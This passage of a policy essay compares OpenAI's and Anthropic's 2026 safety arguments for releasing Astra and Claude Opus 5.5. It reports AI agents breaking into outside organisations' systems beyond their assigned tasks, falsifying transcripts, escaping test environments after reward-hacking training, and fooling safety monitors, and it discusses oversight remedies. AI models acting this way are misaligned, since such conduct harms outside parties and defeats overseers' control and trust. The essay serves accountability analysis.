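These statements are generous, and they rest on what Hugging Face could see, mostly the agents' actions inside its systems. METR also had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, and it found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it fell outside their assigned tasks. At least one declined to take part and described another agent's uploads as malicious. OpenAI may have had no bad intent, but "just completing a task" understates what the agents did.

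The smaller parties were less well represented in public. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had published an endpoint open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (reproduced in Willison, 2026). His statement was useful to Modal's other customers, but he was not speaking for the one whose application the agents had taken over. Organization 1 has no public name, so reporters can't easily ask it or its user what happened. The 14 Hugging Face users depended on a company that had its own reputation to protect.

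METR was the nearest thing to an independent witness. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the inquiry. METR wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

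The terms still affected what METR could establish. It did not examine the earlier incidents in training, how OpenAI had investigated the attack or whether the planned remedies would work. Its staff also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their decisions about editing and redactions. They stood by their findings, which concern the agents' behaviour more than the harm they caused. Some are unflattering, such as the finding that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

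In the Medicare case, the Australian government was the obvious party to speak for the public, but it could do so only after OpenAI had told it about the access. It also had an interest of its own, because it was responsible for the portal's security. In the older version of question 10, Ulrich asks who argues for people who can't speak for themselves. Medicare's users can speak for themselves, but they could not have known about the access for the first 84 days after it happened.

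### Could anyone refuse or obtain redress?

Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had agreed to take part in a test of its defences. OpenAI did not intend to involve them, which removes one ground for blame, but they still had no chance to refuse in advance.

The people affected could complain afterwards. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* found it unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its cyber capabilities. This access is valuable to Hugging Face, which had just struggled to get help from commercial models, but it also makes an affected outsider a user of OpenAI's products on OpenAI's terms.

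Other people have less to gain from such an arrangement. Suppose a researcher had kept unpublished test questions in the private dataset whose rows an agent made public. Once anyone can read the questions, they are no longer much use as a test, because future models may learn the answers in training. The researcher might have lost a year's work but not enough money to justify going to court.

The hearing on 6 October offered a different kind of remedy. OpenAI had to explain its conduct in a setting it did not control, and it conceded that it had fallen short. Under the stricter reading of question 11, a procedure counts as emancipation only if its result could go against the people in charge. An admission meets part of that test but does not by itself entitle the people described in the files to anything.

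METR's "ought" answer is that independent researchers should investigate the root causes of serious incidents. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that a full inquiry might take weeks or months and should examine whether the developer's remedies would work, which METR's own six-day visit did not cover. Shorter inquiries could give the public the basic facts first. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of METR's report posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader wants the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wants the law to require it if companies don't offer it.

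OpenAI's plan also includes a new incident procedure that will establish who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems and coordinate "affected-party notifications where appropriate". That should ensure that alarms reach people beyond the on-call staff. But OpenAI will still decide when notice is appropriate, and the Medicare delay shows how much can depend on that decision.

### Pacing the frontier or continuing to release

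One week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the letter's central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included senior executives and came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies.

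Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that the letter's signatories want the means to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down immediately. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi argues that pacing would take cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments, which will be too late to arrange if nobody lays the groundwork in advance.

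OpenAI argued for continued release in several places, including *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack. It describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew access, used the failures to write new tests and add monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", meaning gradual release in which problems found at each stage are fixed before the next.

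A second argument, about defence, draws on Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", which OpenAI adopted. This is a limited period in which advanced AI can help people repair critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. If the period is short, delaying a model leaves hospitals and power companies with flaws they might otherwise have fixed. By December, the company was also arguing that commercial competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026).

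The two positions are closer than they first appear, and differ mainly over when to slow down and on whose authority. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, OpenAI agreed that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and offered to help build the tools. Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Senior research staff have worried as well as junior staff. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that early results in 2023 left him wondering how to alert people to what was coming.

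Question 12, in its older version, is which worldview determined the outcome. OpenAI released Astra 45 days after telling Hugging Face what had happened, having delayed some of its training and strengthened its safeguards. So the case for release prevailed that time, though OpenAI made concessions to caution.

The July attack also exposes a gap in the argument for iterative deployment, because gradual release keeps early failures small only if the early stages are contained. The internal trial that OpenAI described is a good example of learning from a small failure, since OpenAI's own staff took the risk and could withdraw access. The lesson from Hugging Face was just as valuable, but much of the harm fell on a company that had not agreed to the trial. One of METR's investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a "major warning shot" and possibly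 the last one.

OpenAI has since said that society should choose between these views. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its position that whether to let AI improve itself without human involvement must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". In December, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and said society should decide where to set them. They left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Until somebody settles those questions, Medicare's users appear only in OpenAI's ideal map, not its actual one.

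### A model that nobody planned to release

The safety argument for Astra is an argument for releasing it. Many safety cases have the same boundary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face would not have needed such an argument, because OpenAI had no plans to deploy it.

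OpenAI's rules partly covered unreleased models. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applied to models it had released and, "in some cases", to internal ones that might evade oversight. The July agents did evade controls, so the exception might have covered them, but OpenAI decided which cases to include. OpenAI also says its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and on reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested.

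Testing is risky because OpenAI has to see what the model can do without safeguards to find out which ones a product needs. In its preliminary experiments after the attack, the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding product could reduce agents' tendency to break into outside infrastructure by more than 99 per cent compared with the research setting. Customers were therefore much better protected than Hugging Face was.

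Widening the boundary to include testing would not have been enough to make either breach count as severe. Nobody died, and the known costs were far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in the Preparedness Framework's definition. A developer could assess every unreleased model against that definition and still treat a break-in at one company as tolerable.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI moved the boundary on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or nuclear plants.

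The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main measures:

- Developers should check training tasks for flaws and avoid rewarding models that cheat. OpenAI had found that training sometimes rewarded the research model's relatives for breaking out of bounds.
- They should repeatedly attack their own test environments and every service that a model can reach.
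- They should monitor agents as they work, with a system that alerts someone on call and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm.
- They should keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter.

These measures address causes of the July attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That alone would not be very reassuring, since staff received an alarm on 27 June and let the test continue. Under a newer and more useful rule, OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

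In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that the proposals would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubts whether even that would be enough.

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. Read literally, they might not have covered the ExploitGym test either, because it measured a model's abilities and was not a training run. They could still have helped, because the agents had learnt some of their habits in training. In November, OpenAI described a wider system, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also said it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. If the isolation had worked in July, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face.

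With these changes, the boundary includes people outside OpenAI as potential victims whom the company must protect, but not as participants. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but neither represents the companies whose services an agent might reach. None of the measures The Indian Express lists would notify a Hugging Face user that an agent had tried her password, or give her a way to claim for the damage.

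The new boundary also disadvantages a different group. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow the release of models. If the next model would have found a flaw in a hospital's software, a delay leaves the hospital exposed to that flaw for longer. The hospital has no more say in the delay than Hugging Face had in the decision to run the test.

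## Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 5.5 under the same questions

The twelve questions exposed several weaknesses in OpenAI's argument. This would mean little if they exposed the same weaknesses in every developer's argument, so this section applies them to Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic released the model on 22 September 2026, 19 days after OpenAI released Astra.

### The argument for release

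Anthropic makes its case in three documents. A system card covers Opus 5.5 alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, covers the company's models together, including an unreleased one called Model 2. The thresholds come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July. Anthropic reached these conclusions about Opus 5.5:

- The lower weapons threshold is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons capable of a catastrophe. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached it, so the model needs protections such as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges.
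- The higher weapons threshold is for models that could replace the few specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon, with effects on the scale of COVID-19. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 has not reached it.
- The threshold for automated research depends mainly on whether AI has doubled the speed of AI development. Anthropic found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI.
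- The misalignment threshold is for models with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "low".

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with an earlier one whose alignment risk the company called "very low". The August report made the same change for the company's models as a group, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

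The *Risk Report* supports the "low" rating with eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped detection. If it has, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The rating therefore depends heavily on hidden misalignment being rare. For example, if the chance of a resulting catastrophe were 1 per cent without safeguards, and safeguards prevented 60 per cent of such catastrophes, the remaining risk would be 0.4 per cent. If the chance were 5 per cent, the remaining risk would be 2 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence against hidden misalignment.

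### The two developers compared

| Question | OpenAI and Astra | Anthropic and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficiary | Paying users, OpenAI and its investors; the mission names all of humanity | Paying users, Anthropic and its shareholders; the charter names humanity |
| 2. Purpose | Professional work, science and computer security | Coding and office work; Claude models also speed up Anthropic's own research |
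| 3. Measure of improvement | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, defined in deaths and dollars | Benefits justify the remaining risk of catastrophe, which has no figure |
| 4. Decision-maker | The chief executive or his delegate, for releases and rules; the board can reverse a decision | The chief executive and a safety officer for releases; the board must approve new rules |
| 5. Resources | Training runs, access and release dates | Training runs, access, release dates and staff assignments |
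| 6. Decision environment | A rival's unsafe release can justify looser safeguards | The promise to delay depends on rivals' progress and safeguards |
| 7. Expert | Mostly its own staff, with some outside testers | Mostly its own staff, with outside reviewers; Claude also reviewed the misalignment assessment |
| 8. Expertise | Test results and monitoring | Test results, monitoring and forecasts, some of them redacted |
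| 9. Guarantor | Monitors, restricted access and the approval process | Classifiers, monitors and outside reviews of its risk assessments |
| 10. Witness | METR, for the July attack; no one for some smaller parties | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, for the public in general |
| 11. Emancipation | Outsiders can complain afterwards | Staff can report breaches of the policy; outsiders have no role in it |
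| 12. Worldview | Release in stages and learn from each | A careful developer does more good at the frontier than behind it |

A critic could make similar complaints about both companies on several of these questions. The charter quoted in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) names "humanity" as a beneficiary, which is no easier to check there than in OpenAI's mission. Both companies earn money from models they have themselves judged safe, and neither gives outsiders a procedure that could stop a release. The other answers differ more, especially on how each company measures risk, who can change the measure, how rivals affect it and who checks the result.

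### How much risk is too much?

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI", such as threats to humanity's existence, and gives no figure. The hypothetical computer worm that killed 3,000 hospital patients would meet OpenAI's definition, but a reader could reasonably decide that it falls short of Anthropic's.

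None of Anthropic's four thresholds is about cyberattacks as such, although cyberattacks were the main danger in the argument for Astra. A model could be as good as Astra at breaking into computers, and that ability alone would not put it over any threshold. Anthropic says it handles other concerns through its usage policy and addresses legal definitions of catastrophe in separate compliance documents.

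Anthropic's test covers more than OpenAI's in two ways. The company must explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and its reports must include certain models that it uses only internally, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, gives figures of 62.8 per cent for Model 2 and 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An argument limited to released products would have left out Model 2.

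Much can depend on how Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research. It counts progress as doubled when one year brings as much as two years would at the normal rate. In its example, normal progress multiplies a combined measure of computing power and efficiency by 9 in a year, so doubled progress multiplies it by 81. The threshold also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

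*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted August report. In Anthropic's example, that would mean multiplying by 76 instead of 81. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

On 10 November, seven weeks after releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. As Zinner explains, both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model.

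The November decision doesn't prove the September finding was wrong. But the policy already allowed Anthropic to count a doubling it expected, and readers can't see the forecasts that would show when its expectations changed.

### Who can change the test?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or his delegate can change the thresholds unless the board intervenes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can only propose a change. The board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep it to its public mission. Anthropic must also publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

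These rules make it harder for one person to change the test, but they haven't kept it stable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by 8 July. The May revision narrowed the higher weapons threshold from models that significantly help attackers in general to models that can replace world-leading specialists. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi calls this "another weakening" because it presumes that scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters. A group with a brilliant virologist but too few competent technicians, for example, might get enormous help from a model that couldn't replace the virologist. Anthropic says the new wording better reflects the threat that concerns it. Either way, its finding that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold depends on wording that was then four months old.

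The February rewrite made a larger change by dropping Anthropic's unconditional pledge to pause. Under the original policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

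Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on many developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges this situation "has not yet arisen". It also says specific lists of required controls for future models proved too rigid, so it now asks for strong arguments that a model is safe.

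Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objects that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sets out Calvin's complaints and the reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei pointed to costly decisions, including delaying a Mythos model and filtering biological requests very aggressively. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety, but outsiders can't use them to predict when it will do so again, as the old pledge was meant to let them do.

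Anthropic's argument about rivals is strongest for dangers that any developer could create, since a pause by one developer might do little good. It is weaker for harm that Claude does directly. If a Claude model breaks into a hospital's computer systems, the harm to the hospital is no smaller because a competitor's model might have done the same.

The rewritten policy puts Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the industry in the next, much like an actual map beside an ideal one, which Ulrich might have welcomed. Under the recommendations, third parties would decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Anthropic is therefore open about the gap between its plans and its ideal, though for now its own executives judge whether its arguments are good enough.

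### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and use it to decide what to develop or deploy. They then inform the board and the Trust. The Trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers, but it cannot normally stop a release.

The one exception is when Anthropic judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry but goes ahead largely because its own models add little to that risk. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the report. OpenAI's framework has no such requirement.

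However, the exception depends on management's own assessment. If the executives judge that the industry's risk is low, they don't need the Trust's approval, so their assessment helps determine who makes the decision.

The Trust is also the closest the policy has to a witness. It can represent the public's long-term interests, but the policy does not call for it to hear from particular people a model has harmed.

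### When a rival is close behind

The promises that replaced the old pledge apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good protections, it will delay its model until its own protections are at least as good.

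Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It explains in its log of policy changes that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI also lets rivals affect its safeguards, but the two companies treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI must confirm a rival's careless release before it relaxes its own requirements, so it keeps the stricter rule when in doubt. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has clear evidence about its rivals, and without that evidence it is free to continue. If both companies heard a rumour that a competitor would finish a careless model in two months, OpenAI could not loosen its safeguards on the rumour alone, while Anthropic might no longer have to delay.

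The November threshold decision made it less clear which promises applied. The promises concern a highly capable model that exists or will exist soon, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says the company had activated part of its policy. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticise Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

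On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay that the policy's promises may not have required. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, usually the first stage of training, from November to January for its next frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

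Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The announcement shows that Anthropic, like OpenAI, can choose to slow down despite competition, which is different from owing a delay to others. Investors may not have minded, since HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the newly listed company's shares were up 8 per cent.

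Amodei's own "ought" answer is a law that sets limits for every developer. It would let regulators block a commercial release, and even internal training or deployment, if the risk was unacceptable. A careful company would then have less reason to fear that a careless one would overtake it. Calvin earlier criticised a draft bill from Anthropic for setting an extremely high bar before the government could block a model, so the law's effect would depend heavily on how it defines "unacceptable".

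### How far outside evaluators have got

In September, Anthropic offered to embed outside evaluators, as OpenAI later did, and it has since published terms for their access. METR's October and November reviews don't show how well those terms work, because METR began them under earlier arrangements.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it or removed any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. That agreement supports the rating in the argument for Opus 5.5, although the reviewers checked Anthropic's reasoning more than its underlying data.

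METR had more access for its November study, including interviews with researchers and test scores for unreleased models. It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic removed a lot from the published version. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help others develop AI faster. That is a reasonable ground for withholding them, but doing so leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

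These reviewers have been willing to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Assurance is worth more when the reviewer can reach a conclusion unfavorable to the company, even if the reviewer has no power over the release.

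METR has also tested Anthropic's safeguards from inside the company. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks there acting as a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for current models, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost at once. The safeguard therefore depends on monitoring a model's planning as well as its actions.

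Anthropic's classifiers are another guarantor. According to ai.rud.is, the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in them that the company had not noticed earlier. In October, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic judged that it had met its goal of at least matching the outsiders it pays to do the same work. This goal is more useful than a general promise to improve because it is specific and Anthropic could have failed it, though Anthropic assessed the result itself.

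### Three organisations that Claude models broke into

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator let them reach the internet. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* explains that the models had been told they had no internet access. In one case, a real website had the same name as an invented target.

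The confusion makes the models' behaviour easier to understand but doesn't fully excuse it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model sticks with its first idea despite evidence against it. The other was a willingness to do harm while pursuing a narrow task. Calvin points out that Anthropic had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration.

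According to the letter, the cause was conditions outside the model, but the later explanation attributed part of it to the model itself. That changes the answers to questions 5 and 6, because Anthropic controls how it trains Claude even when another company runs the test.

Anthropic also investigated whether training could encourage such behaviour. It trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed reward hacking, or earning a task's reward by exploiting a loophole. In simulations, that model tried to escape its test environment and attack other organisations' infrastructure. It had behaved less dangerously before this training. The experiment shows that reward hacking can produce the behaviour, but not that it caused the three breaches.

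Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks suspicious actions, ends the test and alerts a person. It also asks outside evaluators to check that their test environments are secure and to tell the model exactly which targets it may attack. These measures could protect other organisations, but they don't give those organisations a say in the tests.

The disclosure on 30 July was to the public, and it does not establish when the three organisations were told. One cannot use question 11 to judge whether Anthropic or OpenAI treated the people affected better without knowing when each breach happened and when each organisation heard from the company.
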